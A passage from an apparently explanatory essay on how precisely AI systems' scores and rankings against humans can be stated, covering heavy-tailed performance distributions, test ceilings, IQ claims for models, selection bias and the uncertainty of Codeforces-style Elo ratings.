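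Researchers can estimate *ξ* from the data, but not precisely. With *k* people above the threshold, the usual estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*. A sample of 555 people has about 56 above its 90th percentile, so an estimate of zero would have a standard error of 0.13, and two standard errors either way would cover every value in the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 400 people above the threshold. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, the sample must include 40,000 people, which is more than a system would have to beat to support "top 1 in 10,000" without fitting a curve. A threshold at the 90th percentile would require only 4,000 people, but the generalized Pareto formula is less accurate there because more of the data come from outside the tail.

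### Is human performance normally distributed?

If human performance were known to follow a distribution with one general shape, researchers could take *ξ* from other studies instead of estimating it each time. Work psychologists have argued about this shape for more than a decade. Their field had long assumed a normal distribution, and even advised managers to adjust or drop the figures of employees who sold far more than their colleagues.

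O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, challenged the assumption that individual performance is normally distributed, using 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, they counted articles published between January 2000 and June 2009 in the five leading journals of each of 54 fields. A power law fitted the data better than a normal curve in all 54 fields. It also fitted better in all 42 samples of entertainers, measured mostly by award nominations, and in 31 of the 42 samples of politicians, measured by elections won or time in office.

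Three of the samples show how far the normal curve was out.

| Sample | People | Expected more than 3 SD above the average | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural researchers, by articles | 25,006 | 35 | 460 |
| Grammy nominees, by nominations | 3,313 | 5 | 64 |
| Members of the US House of Representatives, by terms | 8,976 | 13 | 173 |

In each case there were about 13 times as many exceptional performers as a normal distribution would give. This is strong evidence that the counts aren't normally distributed, though for some of them a normal curve was implausible from the start. The agricultural researchers had published 1.91 articles on average, with an SD of 2.54, so a normal curve would give more than a fifth of them a negative number of articles. A power law can fit the counts better than a normal curve without being correct.

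Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme departures from normality may have come from how performance was measured. They set out seven conditions that a measure should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about the distribution. Among other things, it should combine many behaviours, cover a fixed period, compare people in similar jobs, and include the full range of performers. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, they found that measures that failed one or more conditions could produce highly skewed results, while those that came closer to meeting them fitted a normal distribution better.

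None of the three samples in the table covers the full range of performers. The sample of agricultural researchers excludes everyone who published nothing in the five journals, the Grammy sample excludes musicians without a nomination, and the House sample excludes candidates who always lost. Such selection makes a normal distribution look skewed. If one removes everyone less than 2 SD above the average from a normal distribution and recalculates the average and SD for those who remain, 1.6 per cent of them are more than 3 of the new SDs above the new average. That is over 11 times the 0.13 per cent in a full normal distribution, and not far from what O'Boyle and Aguinis observed.

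Counting people beyond 3 SD is a poor way to choose between the remaining distributions. In the three samples, between 1.8 and 1.9 per cent of people are beyond that point, and several quite different distributions give a similar share and diverge only much further out.

| Distribution | More than 3 SD above its average | More than 10 SD above its average |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13% | practically nobody |
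| Top of a normal distribution (above 2 SD) | 1.6% | 1 in 5 million |
| Exponential | 1.8% | 1 in 60,000 |
| Lognormal (SD of the logarithm = 1) | 1.8% | 1 in 1,200 |

In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) fitted seven distributions to 229 samples with about 625,000 people, including most of the earlier data. They concluded that 171 of the samples, or 75 per cent, had exponential-type tails, either a plain exponential or a power law cut short by an exponential decline. Both correspond to *ξ* = 0. Pure power laws, which the 2012 analysis had favoured, were rare. Samples from routine jobs were often normally distributed, including four of the eight groups of bank tellers.

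The figure of 75 per cent depends heavily on a tie-breaking rule. Joo and colleagues first compared the distributions in pairs and discarded any that fitted significantly worse than another. At that stage, 31 per cent of the samples had an exponential type of tail, 10 per cent had some other shape, and 59 per cent were undetermined. Most of the undetermined samples joined the exponential group only when the researchers broke ties in favour of less flexible curves. For the agricultural researchers, for example, a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both survived the comparisons, and Joo and colleagues chose the second under this rule. The rule is a reasonable way to choose a theory, but it doesn't make the other curve's prediction for the far tail any less likely to be right.

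*How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that lognormal distributions usually seem to fit better than power laws, but that the available data often can't distinguish between the two. It recommends reporting the share of total output that comes from the top 10 per cent or 1 per cent of performers, without committing to a particular distribution.

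The two sides also define performance differently, Beck and colleagues as behaviour at work and Joo and colleagues as accumulated results. Results can be far more skewed than the skills behind them. If a project has five stages and its value is the product of the quality of each stage, someone who is 20 per cent better at every stage produces about two and a half times as much value. Skill can therefore be normally distributed even when output is heavy-tailed.

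Anyone ranking an AI system has enough evidence to reject a normal curve as the default for counts of achievements, but not enough to choose a value of *ξ* for anything else. Test designers also partly determine how scores are distributed by deciding how many hard questions to include and how many points each is worth, so the tail of a reasoning test can't be inferred from data on journal articles. Anyone who has to extrapolate from such a test can estimate *ξ* from its own top scores and report the resulting range of ranks, even if it is as wide as second to 32nd.

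### Fields that rank everyone

Estimating the tail is unnecessary when everyone in the reference population has a score. Codeforces rates all its active users, so counting the higher ratings gives Deep Think's place among them. That count does not depend on the shape of the tail and has no sampling error, although each rating has its own error. Likewise, the system that Ginsburg described outscored every contestant at the 2026 IOI, so its first place there did not have to be estimated from a sample.

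Claims about people who are not on the list again require inference. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to them, because the contestants are not a random sample. For secondary-school students in general, the bound would be far too cautious, since countries choose their IOI teams from their strongest young programmers, and a system that beats them all has beaten much stronger opponents than a random sample of the same size would contain. For adult programmers, the bound could be not cautious enough, because the IOI's age limit excludes nearly all of them.

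## Test ceilings and measurement error in extreme scores

Test scores contain errors, which tend to be largest at the top. If a talented teenager and a professional mathematician both answer every question on a test correctly, their scores show that both are good but not which is better. A test's ceiling is the level above which it can no longer tell test-takers apart. Accuracy usually starts to fall well below the ceiling. Researchers can calculate how quickly it falls using item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer based on a person's ability and the question's properties.

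### How accuracy falls away

In the two-parameter IRT model, which Partchev (2004) explains in *A visual guide to item response theory*, a person of ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance rises around *b*. Ability and difficulty are both measured in SDs from the human average.

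The information a question provides about a person's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when *P* is one half and close to zero when the person is almost certain to succeed or fail. Information adds up across questions if a person's answers are independent given their ability. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√(total information).

Suppose a test has 40 questions, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of +2 SD. The last column of the table covers two standard errors in each direction and assumes that ability is normally distributed.

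| Ability | Expected score out of 40 | Standard error | Rarity of the people within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 20.0 | 0.21 SD | 1 in 18 to 1 in 130 |
| 3 SD | 32.7 | 0.27 SD | 1 in 140 to 1 in 5,000 |
| 4 SD | 38.1 | 0.50 SD | 1 in 740 to 1 in 3.5 million |
| 5 SD | 39.6 | 1.0 SD | 1 in 740 to 1 in 780 billion |

A person whose ability is estimated at 5 SD could be at a level that about 11 million people in the world reach, or at one so rare that we would not expect to find it in anyone who has ever lived. The test was built to measure people near 2 SD, and it does that well. It measures an average person no more precisely than someone at 4 SD, because the average person gets nearly every question wrong.

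Near the top of the scale, a single answer has a large effect on estimated ability. Going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the estimate by 0.07 SD, while going from 38 to 39 raises it by 0.48 SD and changes the person's estimated rarity from one in 27,000 to one in 220,000. With all 40 correct, the most likely ability is infinite, as Partchev notes, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable.

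A perfect score still sets a lower bound on ability. Someone at 3.7 SD above the mean would get all 40 questions right one time in twenty, so by the usual convention we can rule out any lower ability. The score therefore supports a claim of about one in 9,000, but it doesn't show how far above that level the ability might be.

Adding questions of the same difficulty would help very little. Measuring a person at 5 SD as accurately as the test measures someone at 2 SD would take 920 questions of the original difficulty, or 40 with a difficulty of 5 SD. The harder questions would be hard to calibrate on people, because only about one person in 3.5 million is at or above that level.

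### Ceilings in AI benchmarks

Researchers can estimate question difficulty from AI models' answers when too few very able people are available, but the resulting scale does not show how rare an ability is among humans. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) makes such estimates using item response theory (IRT). Halfway through a simulated training run, the most informative questions were those close in difficulty to the model's ability at that point.

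*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed the answers of 12 language models to 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. At the ability of the strongest model, 88 per cent of the questions provided almost no information, compared with 44 per cent at the median ability. These figures treat each question's estimated difficulty as exact, which is a strong assumption when each question has at most 12 answers. When the paper allowed for error in the difficulty estimates, the share for the strongest model fell from 88 to 6.5 per cent. Many of the questions might therefore be hard enough to separate strong models, but the data don't show which ones.

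The same analysis could order only 2 of the 66 possible pairs of models with confidence. The approximations in the method are probably responsible for part of this uncertainty, because with so many questions, sampling error alone would hide only differences of about one percentage point in accuracy.

Newer models show the same problem. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a capability index at 158.6, with a range from 156.4 to 165.9. The upper limit is more than three times as far from the estimate as the lower one, as one would expect if the model failed too few questions to establish a tight upper limit on its ability.

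On the first test in the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning series, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 are tied at 98.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. On the second, their scores range from 91.3 to 95.8 per cent. The first test's ceiling seems to be slightly below 100 per cent, perhaps because a few of its puzzles are faulty or ambiguous.

### Perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

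The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, has only six problems, each worth seven points. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42. The IMO certified the result of Google's official entry, while OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without entering, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Their score was enough for a gold medal, as were the scores of 67 of the 630 human contestants, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad*. Five contestants got full marks, AFP reported in *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

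Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that only six contestants got full marks on that problem. The gap in difficulty made 35 a kind of ceiling, since a system that could barely solve the first five problems would get the same score as one that solved them easily and narrowly missed the sixth. Epoch AI, in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, described the result as realising potential that earlier models already had.

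Easier contests showed even less about the limits of AI models. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions and reported that the best three, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the top 1 per cent of human participants. Yet the models it tested scored below 40 per cent on the 2025 IMO. Part of the difference is that the IMO requires full proofs, but a reader who saw only the first result could have expected much higher IMO scores.

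In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42 at a top maths contest, as did seven of the 666 human contestants, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. These scores don't show whether the systems only just managed the hardest problem or could have solved much harder ones. On a harder paper, either system might have ranked anywhere from first to ninth, or even lower, since some contestants who dropped a point or two may be better mathematicians than some who didn't.

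With only six problems, luck can also affect scores considerably. A system with a 61 per cent chance of solving each problem would solve all six about one time in twenty. By the same convention as before, a perfect score therefore rules out only success rates below 61 per cent. This calculation assumes the problems are equally hard, which they aren't. Two perfect scores from two companies are stronger evidence about AI in general than one, but the evidence about each system still comes from only six problems.

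Problems with no known solution have a much higher ceiling. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* cites AI's disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture as plausibly superhuman. Such a result is better evidence than another perfect score that an AI is more able than the best contestants.

The same essay estimates an IQ from the Olympiad result. About one American gets a perfect IMO score every two years, and some 4.1 million Americans are born each year, so the rate is about one in 8 million. On a normal curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, an IQ of 177 is that rare, so the essay gives the systems a "Math IQ" of at least 177.

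This calculation assumes that anyone who has not gotten a perfect score could not get one. But most people have never trained for an olympiad, and a country can send only six students a year. If only one in a thousand Americans with the necessary talent trained and was selected, the talent would be a thousand times more common than the scores, and the equivalent IQ would be 155. "At least" is also too strong, because a contestant can get a perfect score on a good day.

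### IQ scores for AI models

The website TrackingAI, created by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives more than 30 AI models an IQ test every week and publishes the average of each model's last seven results. It uses Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free online test of 35 visual puzzles with a 25-minute time limit. Test-takers receive a score between 85 and 145, along with a warning that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

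As of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of GPT-6 Astra that worked from the images had solved all 35 puzzles in each of their last seven runs. TrackingAI gave them an IQ of 151. *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), published on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), reported the score under a headline describing AI as "crushing" 99.97 per cent of humanity. Earlier in the year, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* had put that model above 99.96 per cent of humans.

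No person can score 151 on this test, because Mensa Norway reports no scores above 145. TrackingAI obtained the figure by extending the conversion from puzzles solved to IQ points beyond the human range. The percentage then comes from a normal curve rather than from observed scores. On that curve, about one person in 3,000 scores 151 or higher, which is 3.4 SD above average.

One mistake would lower the score to 148, or about one person in 1,500, so the last puzzle alone doubles the claimed rarity. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, a magazine article on societies for people with very high IQs, similarly notes that, for people, the difference between 145 and 150 may depend on one or two questions. Each puzzle in Mensa Norway's test has six possible answers, so someone who can solve 34 of them and guesses the last has a one-in-six chance of a perfect score.

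Averaging seven runs reduces the effect of a lucky run but doesn't remove these problems, because the model faces the same 35 puzzles each time. Seven perfect runs are much weaker evidence of ability than one perfect run on 245 different puzzles would be.

Mensa Norway's test page does not describe a norm sample, so readers cannot tell how many people the scale is based on or how they were chosen. Even a random sample would need about 7,400 people to include ten with an IQ of 145 or more, and about 30,000 to include ten at 151 or more.

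Professional tests have documented norms but the same difficulty at the top. In 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and calculated a verbal IQ of 155. ChatGPT got the maximum score on two subtests, according to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. The norm sample for that edition of the test was 2,450 American adults. A random sample of that size would contain, on average, 0.3 people with an IQ of 155 or higher.

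A model's IQ score can also vary widely between tests. TrackingAI keeps one of its tests unpublished so that models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public Mensa Norway test but 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 scores 136 or higher, while about one in seven scores 116 or higher. The gap was smaller for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 145 on the public test and 136 on the unpublished one; the second score comes from ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Models may have learned the public puzzles, or they may find the unpublished ones harder. Both gaps are much larger than the three points that separate one mistake from none.

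Some evidence suggests that online IQ tests also lose their value for people at this level. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* compared people's scores on an online test with the IQs they reported from earlier tests. The correlation was 0.6 among those who reported an IQ below 140 and −0.02 among those above 140. The essay suggests that the test stops working somewhere between 130 and 140, but some of the drop must have other causes, since correlations weaken in any narrow range of scores and people who report very high IQs may be exaggerating.

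### Regression to the mean

People with extremely high scores usually score lower when they take an equivalent test again. A very high score tends to reflect both high ability and good luck, and the luck is unlikely to be repeated. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because many more people are slightly below any extreme level of ability than above it. A person who scores 4 SD above average is therefore more likely to be a somewhat less able person who was lucky than a more able one who was unlucky.

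The size of the effect depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from error. Kelley's formula, named after the American psychologist Truman Kelley, estimates someone's true score, meaning the average they would get over many equivalent tests:

estimated true score = *R* × observed score + (1 − *R*) × group average,

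where *R* is the reliability. If *R* is 0.9, which is good for a psychological test, and the group average is zero, someone who scores 4 SD above average has an estimated true score of 3.6 SD. About one person in 31,600 scores 4 SD or more above average, but one in 6,300 scores 3.6 SD or more. A small correction to the score has made the person five times less exceptional. (True scores are less spread out than observed ones, so the person's rank by true score would be somewhat better, at about one in 13,500.)

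The formula pulls each score towards the average of the test-taker's group. For a person picked from the general population, that is the human average, which is 100 on an IQ test. An AI system does not come from that population, and nobody would predict a score of 100 before a new model took the test. Shrinking its score towards 100 is therefore unjustified, even though luck can affect its score as much as a person's.

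A more sensible group is comparable AI systems. Suppose that leading models average 3.5 SD on a test and vary half as much as people do. With the same amount of error, the test's reliability within this smaller group is only about 0.69, because real differences make up less of the variation. A model that scores 4 SD has an estimated true score of 3.85 SD. This correction of 0.15 SD is smaller than the 0.4 SD in the human case, even though the lower reliability gives less weight to the model's own score.

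The choice of group matters much more when the score is perfect. In the 40-question example, if we assume the test-taker came from the general population, the most likely ability after a perfect score is 3.8 SD, or one person in 14,000. If we assume the test-taker came from a group of AI systems averaging 4 SD, with a spread of 1 SD, the same answers give a most likely ability of 4.8 SD, or one person in 1.5 million.

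Because an AI system doesn't get tired, developers can give it a second test, which is better than relying on any formula. New questions of the same kind would show how much of the first score was luck. If the first score was at the ceiling, the second test would need harder questions.

### Choosing the best result

Luck becomes a larger problem when someone chooses a score because it is high. Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions of a model and reports only the highest score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the reported score will be too high on average by about one standard error with four versions, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. The same applies if the developer tries several prompts or runs one model several times.

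In the 40-question example, a system with an ability of 4 SD has a 14 per cent chance of a perfect score in one run and a 79 per cent chance of at least one perfect score in ten independent runs. A developer who published only a perfect run would be reporting a real result, but readers could not tell the system from a much better one. In practice, runs on the same questions tend to repeat the same mistakes, which reduces the bias from publishing only the best run.

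In its evaluation of Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind averaged four runs on the 2025 IMO problems and eight on the theory problems of the Physics and Chemistry Olympiads, which avoids the bias. For a benchmark in condensed matter physics, it counted a problem as solved if any one of eight attempts was correct, and applied this rule to every model. A system with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score 94 per cent under that rule. The scores still allow a reasonable comparison between models, but a poor one with a physicist who had a single attempt.

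Readers and journalists also select high scores. On a leaderboard of 30 equally able models, the top score would be about two standard errors above its true value on average, and it is the score most likely to appear in a headline. Choosing between tests has a similar effect. CryptoSlate's headline on o3, for example, gave its score of 136 on one test and left out its 116 on another. Developers who mark their own system's answers can also see the result before deciding whether to announce it, which is harder when they enter a contest officially.

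Human champions benefit from selection too. The seven students with perfect scores in 2026 were the best of 666 on the day, and some of them would probably lose points on another exam. Comparing an AI system's average with the best human result therefore understates the system's relative ability, while comparing its best run with a typical contestant's only attempt overstates it. To test whether a selected system is really better than a selected champion, researchers can give both a new set of problems and ignore the scores that led to their selection.

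## How precise a world ranking is

Commentators placed Gemini 3 Deep Think behind only seven human programmers by comparing its estimated rating of 3455 with a list of other ratings. That comparison requires accuracy to within a few points, because the programmers ranked near Deep Think are so close together.

### How an Elo rating works

The Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected result. If A's rating is *R*ₐ and B's is *R*ᵦ, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

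*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

Two contestants with equal ratings are equally likely to finish ahead of each other, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the higher-rated contestant's odds of doing so by ten. If both ratings were exact, Deep Think would finish ahead of the Codeforces leader, who is rated 337 points higher, in about one contest in eight.

After a game, each player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *P*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *P* is the player's predicted chance of winning, and *K* sets how fast ratings respond to new results. With *K* = 20, a player rated 337 points above their opponent gains 2.5 points for winning and loses 17.5 for losing. A rating stops drifting when the player wins about as often as predicted. Codeforces applies the same idea to contests with thousands of entrants by comparing each person's place with the place expected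 from their rating.

### Rating a system from past problems

A system that has never entered a contest has no rating, so its developers have to estimate one. One way is to give it the problems from a past contest, work out where its score would have placed it, and find the rating that best fits that place. OpenAI did this with twelve contests for an early version of its o3 model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a rating of 2724, which would place the model among the 200 best active contestants.

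The method requires an awkward choice about how to score a model's speed, because Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions and a model can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on another model, makes the simpler assumption that the model submits everything at the start of the contest, and warns that the resulting ratings may not be comparable with people's. *LiveCodeBench Pro* estimates that ignoring typing time adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating.

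The other common method treats each problem as an opponent. A problem rated 3000 is one that a contestant rated 3000 has an even chance of solving during the contest. The system's rating is then the value of *x* for which

Σ 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*rᵢ* − *x*)/400)) = number of problems solved,

where *rᵢ* is the rating of problem *i*. The left-hand side is the number of problems that a contestant rated *x* should solve.

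Google probably used something like this for Deep Think. Google DeepMind reports that the 222 problems came from contests held between April and October 2025 and were all rated above 1500 on clist.by, a site that estimates problem difficulty. It does not give the formula that turned Deep Think's results into a rating of 3455.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) does give its formula, which is the one above. The paper describes a system that coordinates many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper followed Google's rule for selecting problems and also arrived at 222. The system solved 213 of them, for a rating of 3918. When it could run and test its programs before submitting, it solved 218, for a rating of 4263. That is 471 points above the best human, although the paper says the figure is not an official contestant rating.

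Other ratings claimed in 2026 are lower. DeepSeek lists its V4-Pro model at 2919 with a high reasoning setting and 3206 with the maximum one, a difference of almost 300 points for the same model. *Solvita* (2026) describes agents that plan, write, test and attack programs. It inserted them into official contest standings and estimated ratings of at least 3000. A headline about the same project, 网易's *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500* (2026), announced a rating above 3500 and a place in the world's top ten.

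### The standard error of 3455

The problem-as-opponent formula is an item response model in which every question has the same discrimination, *a* = ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576 per rating point. The standard error of the rating is therefore

1 ÷ (*a* √Σ*P*(1 − *P*)).

If all 222 problems had been at Deep Think's level, *P* would be one half for each, the sum would be 55.5, and the standard error would be 23 points. If they had all been 1,000 points easier, Deep Think would have had a 99.7 per cent chance of solving each one, the sum would be only 0.70, and the standard error would be 208 points. We would then expect fewer than one failure in the whole set, and the rating would depend almost entirely on whether one occurred.

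These two cases are only illustrations, because the real problems vary widely in difficulty. Google has not published how hard each problem is, but *Stellar Colosseum* reports how many fall into each difficulty band.

| Estimated difficulty | Problems |
|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 59 |
| 2000 to 2399 | 53 |
| 2400 to 2799 | 44 |
| 2800 to 3199 | 32 |
| 3200 to 3399 | 8 |
| 3400 or above | 26 |

For a system rated 3455, the 112 problems rated below 2400 provide only about 1 per cent of the information, even though they make up half the set. Most of the rest comes from the 66 problems rated 2800 or above. The standard error of the system's rating is between 53 and 83 points, depending on how the difficulties of the hardest 26 problems are spread out. Those difficulties must also be consistent with the two scores that *Stellar Colosseum* reports, which suggests a standard error of about 60 points.

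To convert these errors into ranks, we need the ratings of the people nearby. On one Codeforces leaderboard, the top ten ratings are 3792, 3647, 3631, 3574, 3521, 3515, 3461, 3428, 3378 and 3376, so seven people are ahead of 3455. The next table treats those ratings as exact.

| Difficulty of the 222 problems | Standard error | Ratings within two standard errors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the system's level | 23 | 3408 to 3502 | 7th to 9th |
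| As in the published bands | about 60 | 3335 to 3575 | 4th to somewhere below 10th |
| All 1,000 points easier | 208 | 3039 to 3871 | 1st to roughly 60th |

(The last figure uses the 2024 distribution, in which about 60 active users had ratings above 3000.)

By the same formula, a rating of 3455 corresponds to solving roughly 200 of the 222 problems. One more solution would add about 20 points, enough to move Deep Think from eighth place to seventh, and two fewer would drop it to ninth. Each problem affects the rating more at the level of the *Stellar Colosseum* system, where the five extra solutions raised the rating by 345 points. The standard error at that level is about 110 rating points.

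### Errors that more problems would not remove

The standard error covers only luck in solving this set of problems, and it assumes that the formula and the problem ratings are right. If clist.by rated every problem 100 points too high, Deep Think's rating would also be 100 points too high, however many problems it attempted.

The hardest problems are the most difficult to rate because so few people solve them. The highest difficulty estimate in the set is 4599, and the formula gives the Codeforces leader a 1 per cent chance of solving such a problem. An estimate that high is based on very few successes, possibly none.

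The formula also assumes that a system has the same underlying ability on every problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) rated two small Nvidia models by placing them in the standings of 51 contests and averaging the results. One of them earned an estimated rating above 2600 in one contest and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing in eight attempts. If the results varied between contests with an SD of 400 points, averaging 51 of them would reduce the standard error to 56. But if a model were consistently bad at some kinds of problem, its rating would still depend on how often those problems came up.

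The choice of method can matter more than any of this. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes an advantage of 200 to 300 points to instant typing, and subtracting that from Deep Think's rating would put it far outside the top ten. Google's method may have given Deep Think only part of that advantage, or none. But the ratings of past problems depend on time, because a contestant who runs out of time counts as failing to solve the problem.

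Subtracting 300 points and then two standard errors of 60 points each from Deep Think's rating leaves 3035, which is still above the 99.9th percentile of active users in 2024.

### Why ranks are less certain than ratings

Statisticians have long known this problem from rankings of schools and hospitals. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) described the difficulties of comparing institutions by their results, and stressed the need to allow for uncertainty and interpret apparent differences carefully. Even if a school's average exam result is fairly precise, a small change in that average can move the school past many others when dozens have nearly the same average.

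The Codeforces leaderboard is uneven in the same way. The leader is 145 points ahead of second place, while fourth place is 146 points ahead of eighth. An error of that size would lower the leader by at most one place but could drop the person in fourth place to eighth.

Fifth and sixth place are only six points apart. If those ratings were exact, the person in fifth would finish ahead 50.9 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at which of the two finished ahead would need more than 13,000 contests to be reasonably confident who was better. Their order on the leaderboard provides almost no evidence about which of them is more skilled.

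Human ratings also change. Sixth place required 3470 points on the leaderboard from after 21 March 2026, compared with 3515 on this one. That 45-point difference is about two standard errors of Deep Think's rating in the best case, so the model's rank could change noticeably between leaderboards even if its rating had no error.

### Confidence sets for ranks

The economist Magne Mogstad and colleagues have developed a way to state how uncertain a rank is. A confidence set for a rank is a range of places calculated to contain the true rank in, say, 95 per cent of studies. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for the method, explains how to calculate one from confidence intervals for the differences between the competitor being ranked and each of the others. Another competitor is clearly ahead or clearly behind if the whole interval for that difference lies on one side of zero. The best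 rank in the set is one more than the number of competitors clearly ahead, and the worst is the total number of competitors minus the number clearly behind.

The intervals have to be wide enough that all of them are correct at once in 95 per cent of studies. Ten ordinary 95 per cent intervals would be too narrow, because if their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong in about 40 per cent of studies.

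Suppose that Deep Think's rating has a standard error of 60 points and that each human rating has one of 50, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each difference then has a standard error of 78. A simple correction for ten comparisons widens the interval to 2.8 standard errors in each direction, or 219 points. Of the ten people on the leaderboard, only the leader is further ahead than that, and nobody is clearly behind. The confidence set therefore runs from second place to eleventh among the eleven competitors. (People outside the top ten could push the lower end further down.)

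Even with better problems, Deep Think's rank would remain uncertain. If its standard error were 23, the interval would shrink to 155 points and three people would be clearly ahead, but the confidence set for its rank would still run from fourth to eleventh. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the human ratings, which Google cannot improve by testing Deep Think on more problems.

The usual version of the method relies on approximations that work well in large samples, which is a weakness when a rating depends on a handful of failures. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) provides confidence sets that are valid for any sample size when the data are counts in categories, such as votes for political parties. Codeforces ratings are not simple counts, so applying this to them would take further work.

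AI leaderboards have the same issue. *SWE-Duel* (2026) describes an arena where coding agents write tasks for one another, and it reports confidence intervals with its ratings. Kimi-K2.7 Code ranks third and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fourth because Kimi had one fewer loss, but their intervals overlap, so it would be fairer to describe both as "third or fourth".

### When a system never fails

Like a perfect test score, a perfect record gives no finite maximum-likelihood rating (the rating that makes the observed results most probable). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder* reports that OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. The formula that treats each problem as an opponent has no solution for this result.

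This could easily have happened with the 222 Codeforces problems if they had been easier. If all of them had been 1,000 points below Deep Think's level, it would have had about an even chance of solving every one.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* avoids infinite ratings by using a prior, an assumption made before seeing the results about which ratings are plausible. It chooses the rating that best fits the prior and the results together, so the rating after a perfect score depends heavily on the prior.

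Suppose a system solves twelve problems, each rated 3000, and the prior for its rating is a normal distribution with a mean of 3000. The estimated rating is about 3340 if the prior's standard deviation is 200, and about 3520 if it is 400. On the leaderboard above, 3340 would be outside the top ten and 3520 would be around sixth, even though the system's results are the same in both cases.

A lower limit on the rating requires no prior. A contestant rated 3220 would solve all twelve problems about one time in twenty, so the developer could rule out lower ratings at the usual 95% confidence level and report "at least 3220".

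### Ratings from separate pools

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If Codeforces added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the formula's predictions would stay the same. A rating of 3455 therefore has meaning only relative to other ratings in the same pool, the set of competitors connected by results against one another.

Chess engines and human players usually compete in separate pools, so their ratings can't be compared directly. An engine might be rated 3600 from games against other engines, and a grandmaster 2800 from games against other people. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the engine would be expected to score 99 per cent against the grandmaster. But neither set of games shows how the two scales line up. The engine list's organisers could have added 500 points to every rating, or subtracted 500, and the ratings would fit the games between engines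 equally well.

Games between the two pools would connect them, as long as both sides won some. If the engine wins every game, the results set a lower limit on the gap but no upper one, as with any perfect score. A chain of weaker engines could help, since people can beat the weakest, which can sometimes beat a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the best. However, errors accumulate along the chain. Five links with independent standard errors of 30 points each would give a total standard error of 67 points, assuming that a 100-point advantage means the same thing against an engine as against a person.

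The *SWE-Duel* ratings have no such connection to people, because only AI agents compete. To rank a new agent, the organisers schedule five well-chosen matches instead of one against each of the ten existing agents. But however many agents join, we could not work out from their ratings how many human programmers are better than a given agent.

Deep Think's rating is better connected to human ratings, because people attempted the same problems and their results determined the difficulties. This connection is strong for problems that people of many levels solve, but weak for the hardest ones. Taken at face value, the *Stellar Colosseum* system's rating of 4263 means that the system would finish ahead of the Codeforces leader 94 per cent of the time. That prediction depends mostly on the few problems in the set that even the leader would usually fail to solve.

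## Contests between AI systems and the best humans

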